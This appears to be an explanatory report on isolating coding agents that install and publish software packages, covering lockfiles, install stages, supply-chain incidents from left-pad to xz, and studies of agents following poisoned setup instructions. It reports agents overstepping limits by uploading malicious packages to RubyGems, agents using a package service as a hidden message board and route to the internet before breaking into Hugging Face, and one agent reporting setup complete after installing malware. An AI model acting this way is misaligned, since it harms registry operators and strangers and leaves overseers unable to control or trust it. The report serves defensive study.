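# Isolation and security of AI agents that modify and publish software packages

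## How software packages are installed and published, and what a coding agent does

A software package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number, which a programmer can add to a project with one command instead of writing the same functions again. Programmers upload packages to a registry, or package index, a public service that stores them and lets anyone download them. JavaScript has the npm registry, Python has PyPI and Ruby has RubyGems. A program called a package manager downloads and installs packages on the programmer's own machine. JavaScript's package manager is also called npm, and Python's is usually pip. According to ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*, the large registries together serve trillions of downloads a year, and many of them run on donated infrastructure with a team of two or three people.

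Coding agents now use this system alongside people. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a task. An agent that works on a package has to install other people's code on the machine where it runs, and with the right permissions it can publish its own code. Most security questions about these agents concern how much installing and publishing to allow.

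### Dependencies, versions and lockfiles

A dependency is a package that another package needs. A project lists its direct dependencies by name. Those packages have dependencies of their own, which become the project's transitive dependencies even though nobody on the project chose them. Debian's *package locks* (a manual page for npm) describes the smallest case, in which package A depends on B, and B depends on C. A's author can require an exact version of B in A's dependency list. But if somebody else writes B, A's author can't use that list to refuse a new release of C, even when B has not changed.

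Most projects specify a range of versions rather than an exact one. In *The package-lock.json guide*, Copes gives the example of a project that specifies the web framework Fastify at "^5.6.0". This allows later releases with the same first number, so an install might bring 5.6.0 today and 5.8.1 some months later. By convention, the first number goes up when a release would break existing users' code. Ranges let projects receive bug fixes without any effort, but they would also let in a malicious release numbered 5.8.2.

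A lockfile narrows this down by recording the exact version of every package in the tree, usually with the address it came from and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If one byte of the file changes, so does the hash, and the package manager can reject the download. npm's documentation page *package-lock.json* tells programmers to commit the lockfile with the source code, so that colleagues and automated builds install the same tree.

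When run with no package name, `npm install` follows the lockfile if the versions in it fit the project's ranges. Otherwise, it picks new versions and rewrites the lockfile. A stricter command, `npm ci`, requires the lockfile to agree with the ranges. So if an agent changes a range from ^7.0.0 to ^8.0.0, the next `npm install` picks new versions and records them in the lockfile. The hash in the lockfile is evidence that a file hasn't changed since it was recorded, but not that the file was harmless to begin with.

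### One install, from name to running code

Take `npm install sax`, an example from npm's own manual. Andrew Nesbitt, who helps to maintain the package manager Homebrew, divides a command like this into six stages. As Nesbitt (2026), in *The stages of package installation*, describes them, the package manager:

1. asks the registry which packages and versions exist and what each of them depends on;
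2. works out a single set of versions that satisfies every range at once;
3. downloads those versions and checks them against their hashes;
4. unpacks the archives into the project's directory;
5. builds whatever arrived as source code and needs compiling for this machine;
6. runs any final commands that the packages' authors have supplied.

The command names no version of sax, so npm will normally take the one that its publisher has tagged "latest".

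In theory, package installation is easy to secure by cutting the network connection after unpacking. Only the build and the final commands run code from the package, and they should not need the network. The earlier steps that do need it, fetching metadata and downloading, run no package code.

According to Nesbitt, almost no common package manager works this way. For most of pip's history, the only reliable way to learn a source package's dependencies was to run a program inside it, so pip could execute code from dozens of versions that it would then reject. During installation, many npm packages with compiled parts download a prebuilt binary instead of compiling one. The binary comes from a separate address that isn't in the lockfile, and the package manager has no hash for it. An observer therefore can't identify a point in an ordinary install before which no code has run, or one after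 which nothing contacts the network.

Install scripts are commands that a package runs on the user's machine during installation. They have legitimate uses, such as compiling code, but they run with the permissions of whoever ran the install command, often before anyone has looked at the package. In July 2026, npm version 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). A project must now approve them package by package, and npm saves the approvals in package.json, the same file that lists the dependencies, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

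This is an improvement, but it leaves two gaps that matter for agents. An agent that can edit package.json can also approve scripts, unless a person reviews that change. The rule also covers only installation, so a package's ordinary code still runs when the project's program or tests load it.

### One release, from commit to other people's machines

The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes how to publish a Python package. The maintainer starts from the source tree, usually at a commit (a recorded change) tagged with the new version number. A configuration file gives the package's name and version and specifies the build tool. The build tool produces a source distribution, which contains enough to build the package from scratch, and one or more "wheels", which a user's machine only has to unpack. The maintainer uploads these files to PyPI, where anyone can get them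 by running `pip install` with the package's name. If no wheel suits the user's machine, pip downloads the source distribution and builds it there, which runs the maintainer's build code on that machine.

Many projects use a forge for the middle of this work. A forge is a service, such as GitHub, GitLab or Forgejo, that hosts repositories, reviews, automated builds and often packages. When somebody pushes a commit, the forge starts a job on a runner, the machine that executes the builds and tests. Uploading a package requires a publishing credential, a token or identity that lets its holder release a new version. Often the runner can use that credential and publishes a release automatically when a new version tag appears. In such a project, anyone who can push a tag can in practice publish a release, including an agent that has never held a token.

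The registry checks the credential but generally does not check the quality of the code. npm, for example, does not review packages before they go live. After the upload, every project whose version range includes the new version can pick it up at its next unlocked install. Other machines may process the package sooner. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* describes a service named RubyDoc that automatically builds documentation for packages uploaded to RubyGems. A new package can therefore cause work on a server whose operators never decided to install it.

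### What the agent needs at each step

A coding agent can take part in every step of these two cycles, but its needs differ a good deal from step to step.

| Step | What the agent does | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changes source code, version ranges, build settings | Read and write files in the project |
| Install | Fetches dependencies and sometimes runs their scripts | Reach a registry or an internal substitute; write files; run package code |
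| Build | Compiles the code and makes the files for upload | Run programs; in principle, no network |
| Test | Runs the project together with its dependencies | Run programs; sometimes reach a test database or similar service |
| Release | Pushes a tagged commit or uploads the package | Write to the repository on the forge, or use a publishing credential and reach the registry |

Every step in this table up to and including testing can happen on a disposable machine that someone can delete if something goes wrong. The last step, publishing, is different because nobody can recall a release from the computers that have already installed it. An agent can therefore do nearly all of the useful work without permission to publish, and leave the upload to a person or to a separate job that the person starts.

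For the other rows, the usual means of containment is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Its network rules often use an allowlist, which names the only destinations the sandbox may contact. The sandbox in Docker's *Policies*, for instance, blocks all outgoing web traffic unless a rule permits it, and comes with a ready-made allowlist that includes package managers and code hosts. An organisation can also run a package mirror, an internal service that supplies packages in place of the public registry. One common type, the caching proxy, fetches a package from the public registry when someone first requests it and keeps a copy. The proxy needs internet access to do this, but the agent can then install packages without any internet access of its own.

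### Three directions of harm

A package can harm the agent that installs it. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) reports that the security company Sonatype counted more than 450,000 new malicious packages in 2025, most of them on npm. More than half were registry abuse, much of it automated bulk publishing, so the figure probably overstates how many packages steal anything. But the common tactic across the categories was to run code at install time, on machines that hold passwords and access tokens.

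The worm Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program, hit npm in September 2025. According to *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026), it spread through post-install scripts and also wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code, so that it would survive a clean-up and run again with the agent's privileges. Nesbitt also cites a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an attacker took over a coding assistant's session and used poisoned package recommendations to spread the worm to roughly 100 internal repositories. In such cases, the boundary between a package's code and the user's files and credentials fails. In a sandbox that contained no credentials and could not write to the agent's settings, the worm would have had little to steal and could not have used those settings to survive a clean-up.

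An agent can also harm strangers through the packages it publishes or the network connections it makes. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, established from the packages themselves that agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems on 11 May 2026. TechRadar reports RubyGems' own count as more than 2,000 over two days. The agents used the packages to make RubyDoc's servers run code and fetch public documents from British government websites. OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own. It said they had used the platform "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" (Reuters, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026).

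That may well be true of the goal, but the people who run RubyGems still had to close new registrations for four days. The packages could cause this damage without anyone installing them, and the agents could publish them without an existing maintainer's credential because RubyGems lets newcomers open accounts. The limit on what the agents could send out failed. Blocking uploads to public registries would have prevented the damage, whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

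Finally, an agent can affect a service that it shares with other agents. OpenAI ran a number of agents in sandboxes without internet access and let them install software through Artifactory, a package service that it hosts internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May 2026 agents began writing files into Artifactory as messages to one another. They then found a way to make the service, which had internet access, send requests for them. By 4 July their activity had taken the service down completely.

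The agents needed neither a malicious package nor a publishing credential for this. They started with permission to install dependencies, which is about the most ordinary permission a coding agent has. The package service failed as a boundary because agents could write to it and it could reach the open internet. If the service had given agents read-only access and had no general route to the internet, the agents would not have had their first message board or their first way onto the internet. The directions can also combine, as when the same agents later used their internet access to break into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models.

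### Why not switch the network off

Cutting off the agent's network access entirely would deal with much of this, and for some tasks it is the right choice. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex by default runs a project's setup scripts with full internet access, then turns the connection off before the agent starts. If the setup has installed everything the task requires, the agent can edit, build and test offline.

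An agent may discover partway through a task that it needs a package the setup didn't install, or its task may be to update a dependency and see what breaks. Updating dependencies is a routine part of maintaining a package, and it requires a source of new versions. Superconductor, which sells software for running coding agents, states in its documentation that agents cannot install packages in "no access" mode.

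Coding agents also need access to more than one registry. OpenAI's preset allowlist for "common dependencies" has about seventy domains, including those of registries for about a dozen programming languages, several Linux distributions, container registries and code hosts. Some of these domains, such as GitHub, serve content that anyone can upload, so the list allows access to much more than packages. Codex can also restrict requests to the types meant for reading, because a domain that is safe to download from may accept uploads as well.

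Opening the network only for the install command still lets package scripts send out any secrets they find. According to *Network Security*, part of the documentation for a small sandboxing tool called sboxd, `npm install` downloads packages and runs their scripts in the same process, so the scripts can use the connection opened for the download. The new default in npm 12 reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some packages do not work until their scripts have run.

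The cleaner fix is to separate downloading from building, as a few package managers do. Nesbitt gives the example of opam, the OCaml package manager, which since 2018 has downloaded packages outside its sandbox and then built them inside it with no network access; Homebrew is moving to the same approach. If an npm package fetches a binary from another address during installation, the offline build will fail unless someone has already made a copy of that binary available to it.

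## How changes to widely used packages caused harm, 2016 to 2024

Coding agents install packages from a system that people had already broken several times. Between 2016 and 2024, single changes to packages reached thousands of projects. These incidents involved a deletion, a change of maintainer, a clash of names, an owner's protest and a backdoor that took more than two years to prepare. In each case the package manager worked as designed, but someone was wrong about whom or what to trust.

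### Removal: left-pad, 2016

left-pad was a JavaScript package of eleven lines that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Its author, Azer Koçulu, also owned a package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. The company that ran the npm registry awarded it to Kik. On 22 March 2016, Koçulu withdrew kik and 272 other packages, including left-pad, without warning the projects that used them.

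Within minutes of left-pad's removal, npm was seeing hundreds of failed requests per minute, many from projects that depended on left-pad only through other packages. Another programmer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but he had to number it 1.0.0 because npm never lets anyone reuse a version number. The replacement did not fix installs of Babel, a widely used JavaScript compiler, because Babel depended on a package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored the original from a backup two and a half hours after the trouble began.

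Programmers had assumed that a published version would stay available. Requesting an exact version, the usual protection against a bad new release, did not help because that version had been removed. Anyone could also take the names of the removed packages, and volunteers published dummy packages under some of them to keep attackers out. The following week, npm announced a policy that authors could no longer withdraw a version more than 24 hours old by themselves, and that a placeholder would hold the name of any package that was completely removed.

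That policy restrained authors, but npm itself could still make mistakes. In January 2018, according to its *Incident report* (2018), npm wrongly removed a user and blocked all 102 of that user's packages, which again disrupted many people's installs.

### Handover: event-stream, 2018

Dominic Tarr had 422 packages on npm. One of them, event-stream, had gone two years without a release, although 3,931 other packages used it. In 2018 a user called right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave the newcomer full publishing rights.

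*A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (Grander and Tal, 2018) gives a timeline of the attack. On 9 September, right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6 with a new dependency, flatmap-stream, which was then harmless. A week later right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0, so anyone reading the newest code would have found nothing odd. Projects that accepted only version 3 releases stayed on 3.3.6. On 5 October, a malicious version of flatmap-stream was published, and those projects could pick it up the next time they installed dependencies without a lockfile.

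npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the malicious code did nothing unless it ran in the release build of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. There, it inserted more code to steal the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay at first said that no public release contained the malicious code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

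The attack was discovered because the attacker had used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a deprecation warning. On 29 October a programmer puzzled by the warning reported seeing it in nodemon, a development tool that depended on event-stream. Another user recognised the attack three weeks later, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared. Grander and Tal think the attack would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning. Tarr couldn't withdraw the release himself because he no longer had publishing rights.

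The mistaken assumption was that trust in a package carries over to its next maintainer. Reviewing the 9 September change would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the dependency it added did not yet contain malicious code. Once the attack was public, organisations that installed all their packages through one service could quickly block the malicious versions there. *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* describes how Microsoft did this in Azure DevOps, its service for hosting and building software.

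### A public package with an internal name: dependency confusion, 2021

Many companies write packages for their own use, under names that exist only on an internal registry. The researcher Alex Birsan collected some of these names and published packages under them on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. PortSwigger's *Bug hunter rewarded with $130k payout for ‘dependency confusion’ vulnerability* (2021) reports that machines at more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, installed his public packages in place of the internal ones. The companies had given him permission to test them, according to Duo's *Keeping dependencies straight in the software supply chain*, and they learned of the weakness from him.

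Willison (2021) points out that pip, when given an extra index, installs the highest version of a package it finds in either one. A stranger can therefore get their own package installed by publishing it under the same name with a higher version number. Developers had assumed that a package name refers to the same package in every index.

An attacker exploited the same weakness in a real attack in December 2022. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, distributed a package called torchtriton from its own index for users of its nightly test builds. The attacker registered the name on PyPI, and for five days pip installed the attacker's version for Linux users of the nightly builds. That version was designed to upload files from the user's home directory, including the folder that usually holds SSH keys for logging in to other machines. The malicious program ran when other code imported the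 package, so a ban on install scripts would not have stopped it.

Companies can prevent this by making their internal names impossible for outsiders to claim. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends scopes, which are prefixes such as "@mycompany" under which only one organisation can publish. It tells companies never to let an internal registry merge public and internal versions of the same package. This also prevents an accidental failure, in which a public package needs the public "foo" but gets the company's unrelated internal "foo" instead, which breaks the build.

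Microsoft made such blocking the default in its own package feeds on 9 February 2021, the day Birsan published his findings (Omokoh, 2021, *Changes to Azure Artifacts Upstream Behavior*). Some customers replied to the announcement that their builds had failed because they could no longer get newer public versions. Attackers were still using the technique in May 2026, when a campaign imitated internal tools at Microsoft, Google Cloud and PayPal, with version numbers such as 99.9.x (OSV, 2026, *MAL-2026-3323*).

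### Sabotage by the owner: colors and faker, 2022

On 8 January 2022 Marak Squires, who owned the npm package colors, published versions of it containing an endless loop. *Open source maintainer pulls the plug on npm packages colors and faker* (Ben Josef, 2022) traces the loop to a deliberate change. Squires also removed the working code from faker, his package for generating test data. People initially suspected a break-in, according to Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer*.

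Nearly 19,000 packages depended directly on colors, and at least 42,000 more did so indirectly. Tools such as Amazon's aws-cdk began to print meaningless text, and bug reports arrived almost at once. FOSSA (2022) reported that npm had removed the sabotaged versions of colors by the evening of 10 January.

The episode showed that a package's rightful owner may deliberately break it. Identity checks cannot prevent this. CNCF's *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer* mentions that the maintainers of npm's top 100 packages had to use two-factor login a few weeks after the sabotage, but Squires was the legitimate account holder and would have passed.

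research!rsc's *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022) puts much of the blame on npm's design. Because npm takes the newest version that a range allows, users end up running combinations that no developer has tested. Lockfiles don't solve this for people who install a finished tool: when somebody installs aws-cdk, npm ignores the lockfile that its developers used. The essay proposes that npm should instead install the versions the tool's developers tested. A new release of colors would then reach aws-cdk's users only after aws-cdk's developers had tried it, and each other tool would adopt it separately. The price is that security fixes would also arrive later. That is a real cost, though for most packages it seems smaller than the cost of making every user a tester.

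### A prepared backdoor: xz, 2024

xz is a compression library present on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it, unpaid and largely alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless contribution. The following spring, other accounts began to complain about slow progress and to press Collin to hand over the project. research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) judges that they were probably fakes created for this purpose. Collin had told them that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was a hobby.

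Jia Tan made their first release in March 2023. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) count 2.6 years of involvement in total and find that Jia Tan did most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations and the build system. This work earned trust because it was useful.

On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published xz 5.6.0 with a backdoor that could let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Most of the malicious material was in the public repository, disguised as test files. The original maintainer, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that the code that activated the backdoor was never in the repository. That code was only in the release archive, which Linux distributions download and build. The difference between the archive and the repository did not look suspicious because packaging tools normally add files to an archive, as Przymus and Durieux explain.

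Memory-checking tools reported errors in early March. Jia Tan responded with a plausible but misleading fix, then released version 5.6.1 with altered backdoor files. Later that month Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that SSH logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3 and traced the delay to the library. He warned the Linux distributions on 28 March and the public a day later. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that few distributions had adopted the bad versions by then, mostly in pre-release editions.

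The release here did not match its source code, which is why comparing the two has since become an important check. Years of good work also proved to be weaker evidence of good intentions than people had assumed, because a patient attacker can do that work too.

### Estimating how far a release spreads

A rough estimate of how many installs a bad release reaches needs three numbers:

installs reached = installs per hour × hours available × share that accepts new versions automatically

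A hypothetical package with 10 million downloads a week is downloaded about 59,500 times an hour, or about 179,000 times in 3 hours. If a bad version is available for those 3 hours, and 30% of the downloads come from systems that accept new versions automatically, the bad version is installed about 54,000 times. This estimate depends on the 30% figure, which is assumed rather than measured.

The same calculation gives a much larger number for colors, which had over 20 million weekly downloads according to Heimdal Security's *The npm libraries colors and faker were corrupted*. If the sabotaged versions were available for 48 hours and the share was again 30%, they reached about 1.7 million installs.

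The number of downloads can be much higher or lower than the number of people affected. One automated build may download a package hundreds of times, while a caching proxy may download it once and supply a thousand machines. Some installs also do no damage. event-stream's malicious dependency was downloaded millions of times but targeted only the Copay wallet, where a single build could pass the code on to all of the wallet's users. The formula doesn't apply to package worms like those of 2026, because each infected machine can publish more infected packages.

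It is still useful for comparing defences. In the hypothetical case, removing the bad version after one hour instead of three cuts the total to about 18,000. Reducing the share that accepts new versions automatically from 30% to 5% cuts the total to about 9,000, and doesn't require anybody to notice the problem quickly. The backdoored version of xz was available for 33 days, but the harm was limited because few production systems had adopted it.

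### Accidents, malice and the defences that cover both

Whether a change visibly breaks something is a better guide to which defence will work than whether the harm was intended. Koçulu deleted his packages on purpose, but the effect on users was the same as that of npm's clerical error two years later. Squires meant to cause damage, but his release behaved like an ordinary bug. Many users complained immediately about left-pad and colors, whereas event-stream and xz still worked normally while their malicious code stayed dormant.

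| Defence | Accidental breakage | Malicious change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an internal copy of every dependency | Installs continue after a removal | Helps if the copy is older than the bad release |
| Lock exact versions | Keeps out a faulty new release, but fails if the locked version disappears | Keeps out a bad new release until somebody updates |
| Test before adopting | Catches most visible failures | Would have caught colors; unlikely to catch event-stream |
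| Wait before adopting | Other users may meet the bug first | Works if somebody notices in time |
| Reserve internal names | Prevents accidental clashes | Prevents dependency confusion |

Locked versions and an internal copy work best together, because each covers the other's main weakness. With both, a project would have kept building through the left-pad and colors incidents. Delaying updates by a week is easy and would have avoided the colors incident, but not event-stream or xz, which went undetected for 52 and 33 days respectively. An agent that updates a dependency and then runs the project's tests relies on the defence attackers can most easily plan for, because they can run the tests too.

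## Agents install packages on their own, 2023 to 2026

In the incidents up to 2024, people chose the dependencies, though they rarely looked at them closely. A coding agent can choose a package's name, source and version itself, and can run the install command before anyone reads it. Research on how this goes wrong first focused on package names.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that relies on nonexistent packages, an error researchers call package hallucination. If somebody registers the invented name, the next person or agent to follow the same suggestion installs that stranger's code. Since April 2025, the usual word for registering such names has been "slopsquatting", a blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting" (registering misspelt versions of real names).

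In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models were recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. A command of that name exists, but the package that provides it is called huggingface_hub. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Many of those downloads may have been automated. The README of an Alibaba research repository also used the name, which is stronger evidence that people had copied it.

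In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and others written by a language model. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers collected about 205,000 different invented names. They also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. According to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find a useful name by asking a model ordinary questions.

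Those were models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked each suspicious name against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so the old gap between open and commercial models had closed at this level. But the best result was no better than the best of 2024, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher figures, largely because Churilov had counted some correct code as wrong where a package's import name differs from its install name.

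Churilov also checked whether anyone was registering these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared on a registry within about six months, and one of those carried malware that npm removed. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for the whole period. This made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to reveal anything except a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that belonged to packages the registries had already removed as malware.

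Small models that run on a developer's own machine do worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, which fell to 11.5% when the researchers added retrieved reference text to the prompt. Checking that a package exists before installing it would miss many invented names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names that small local models invent already exist on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes or as names that somebody has claimed.

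These rates come mostly from models answering a question in a single response. An agent can also read the project's files and query the registry. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) includes a control test in which the code imported Celery, a well-known Python library, but the documentation named no package to install. All seven models inferred the right name in every run. The test covered only one well-known package, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that invented names are a smaller problem for agents than the installation instructions they read.

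### Setup instructions that mislead the agent

Bagmar and Saraf's study, published in July 2026, focused on those instructions. They wrote twelve scenarios, each a Python project with working code and one trap in its documentation, dependency list, build file or error messages. An attacker could plant most such traps by changing only text, for instance through a contribution that appears to update the README. The traps fell into five classes: wrong names, untrusted sources, versions with known vulnerabilities, a poisoned configuration file and a misleading error message.

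The researchers tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and manages its permissions. Every agent received the same request to read the project files, install the dependencies and check that the project worked. Most scenarios had ten runs per combination, and those that varied the package had thirty. A run counted as a detection only if the agent avoided or reported the trap before installing anything.

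The table gives the number of detections for five of the traps.

| Harness and model | Similar spelling (of 30) | Registry on the same machine (of 10) | External registry (of 10) | Extra index inside the dependency list (of 10) | Vulnerable version (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
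| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents detected obvious misspellings in almost every run, and in all 270 runs where the misspelling was in the project's dependency list. Names that differ from the real one mainly in punctuation, such as azurecore for azure-core, were harder to detect, and Cursor installed them in 28 of 30 runs. A file with 377 misspelt names did not make the agents more suspicious overall, although some combinations detected the problem every time and others never did.

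Most combinations, however, installed packages from a registry they had no reason to trust when the project's files told them to. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that this comes from training data, in which many security warnings mention misspelt packages, while extra package indexes appear as a routine part of company setups. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Dependency confusion was a partial exception. Every combination using Claude Code or Copilot CLI avoided it in all ten runs, sometimes only because the agent had split the installation into separate commands to prevent version conflicts.

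Detection rates varied greatly with the harness. Under Claude Code, Opus 4.8 detected the registry on the same machine in all ten runs. Under Copilot CLI, with an identical project, it did so in 9 of 30. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern on the external registry, with no detections under Claude Code and ten out of ten under Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to a pause before commands in Claude Code and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt. But the comparison changed the whole harness at once, so it can't isolate the effect of either feature. The runs were also non-interactive, so nobody was there to make use of a pause.

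When Opus refused, it had often downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected secrets from the user's environment. In a failed run on the same project, Sonnet reported that setup was complete.

None of the nine combinations refused to install a version with a known vulnerability. Opus named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs under Claude Code, but only after installing the package. This is less serious than a late warning about malware, because a vulnerability causes no harm until someone exploits it, and the developer can still update the package before release. None of the combinations followed the misleading error message's instruction to install a package that the project had never listed.

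A smaller test on npm and Cargo, Rust's package manager, produced similar results for untrusted sources. In that test, only Opus refused before installing, and only when the npm registry was external. The study's main weakness is that most traps had a single version, so a different address or package could have changed the rates. The runs also date from June 2026, before some newer models came out.

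### Security prompts and a check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf then tried three security prompts on the Codex models, using the extra index inside the dependency list. They ran each prompt 15 times across three models. The models detected the extra index in 33% of runs when asked generally to be careful about security, 87% when told to verify package names and sources, and 93% when given an explicit rule about sources other than PyPI.

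With no security prompt, the detection rate was 0%. That was probably low by chance, because the same models had detected the same trap in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment. If so, the general request to be careful achieved little, and nearly all of the improvement came from telling the agent what to look for.

None of these prompts made the Codex models refuse a vulnerable version, but a prompt that asked about versions raised Sonnet's refusals from two in ten runs to all ten. Sonnet evidently had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. Similarly, Sonnet installed a package from the untrusted registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it identified the problem every time, but the package's code had already run.

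The alternative is to take the decision away from the model. Many harnesses can run a hook, a program of the user's choosing that inspects each action beforehand and can block it. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one of about 400 lines that examines `pip install` commands. It checks whether:

- the name closely resembles that of a popular package;
- the package exists, and is at least thirty days old;
- the command, a dependency list or a configuration setting points to an unapproved source;
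- the version has a known vulnerability that a later release fixes.

The hook blocked ten of the eleven scenarios tested. It missed the one in which an error message suggested a package, because the package was real and looked ordinary. The hook's name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI, a tolerable rate.

Ten out of eleven is an optimistic figure, though, because the researchers built the hook for those scenarios. The hook also examines only the install command, so it would miss packages installed with `uv sync`, which installs whatever the project's files list. Every organisation has to adapt the hook's list of approved sources. A company with its own package mirror wants its agents to install from that mirror instead of PyPI, and a rule that rejected all unfamiliar addresses would block the mirror.

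### Outdated versions and YUL

An agent can also choose a vulnerable version of a package when no attacker is involved. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study in which Singla and colleagues compared 117,062 dependency changes. Agents selected a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. One reason is that a model's training data doesn't include versions released after the data was collected.

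*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents on 60 programming tasks across six ecosystems, running each task three times per agent. None of the tasks mentioned a dependency. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs where it used the expected package (29%). The open-source harness OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 such runs (39%).

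The difference between ecosystems depends mostly on whether the agent has a convenient way to look up the newest release. Neither agent declared an outdated version on npm or PyPI, where the usual commands find the newest release automatically. GitHub Actions, which runs automated builds from steps that other people publish, has no such command, so both agents wrote the version from memory, and it was outdated every time. For example, they used version 4 of a common step when version 7 was available.

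GitHub Actions raises the averages considerably. Without it, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Most of DeepSeek's remaining cases were on Maven, the main package system for Java, where it often wrote version numbers from memory and sometimes consulted an out-of-date index. Some old versions were sensible choices. In a task for an old version of Java, both agents usually chose an older release of the Kotlin language because newer ones would not have worked.

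YUL is a hook that checks the manifest, the file in which a project declares its dependencies. When the agent tries to save a change to that file, YUL first reads the proposed contents and looks up every package in its registry. It blocks the change if a package doesn't exist, if the agent has pinned an old version, or if the version range excludes the newest release. It then returns the version to use. In the paper's example, YUL blocks a change that specifies numpy 1.26.4, and the agent resubmits it with 2.5.4. YUL also checks install commands that name a version.

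With YUL running, the agents ended on the newest release in 39 of 42 cases for Opus (93%) and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek (96%). Two failures came from a part of Cargo's manifest that YUL couldn't read, and one from a real compatibility problem. In the other two, DeepSeek rejected the correct version because it treated YUL's message as an attack. The release was unfamiliar to the model, and OpenCode hadn't identified the message's source. The same suspicion appeared in DeepSeek's output in 11 runs altogether. Claude Code's system prompt instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, and Opus followed them without objection.

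YUL's definition of a good version is more troubling than these gaps. The newest release contains the latest security fixes, but the fewest people have examined it. If an agent with YUL had added colors while the sabotaged release was the newest version, it would have had to accept that release. Requiring the newest release also conflicts with a cooldown, a rule against installing versions younger than a set age. A compromise would be to require the newest release that has passed the cooldown, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Sharma and colleagues mention that cooldowns delay updates, but they did not test how many malicious releases YUL would let in.

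### The worms of May and June 2026

Earlier in 2026, two worms had already shown how much harm a new release of a trusted package can do. Mini Shai-Hulud started in April with packages related to the software company SAP and grew much larger in mid-May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The attackers took over projects' automated release processes and used them to publish hundreds of malicious versions, including 84 releases of packages from TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript libraries.

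The builds could also publish packages, so an attacker who controlled a build could publish under a trusted name. A separate release step that required a person's approval would have been much harder to abuse.

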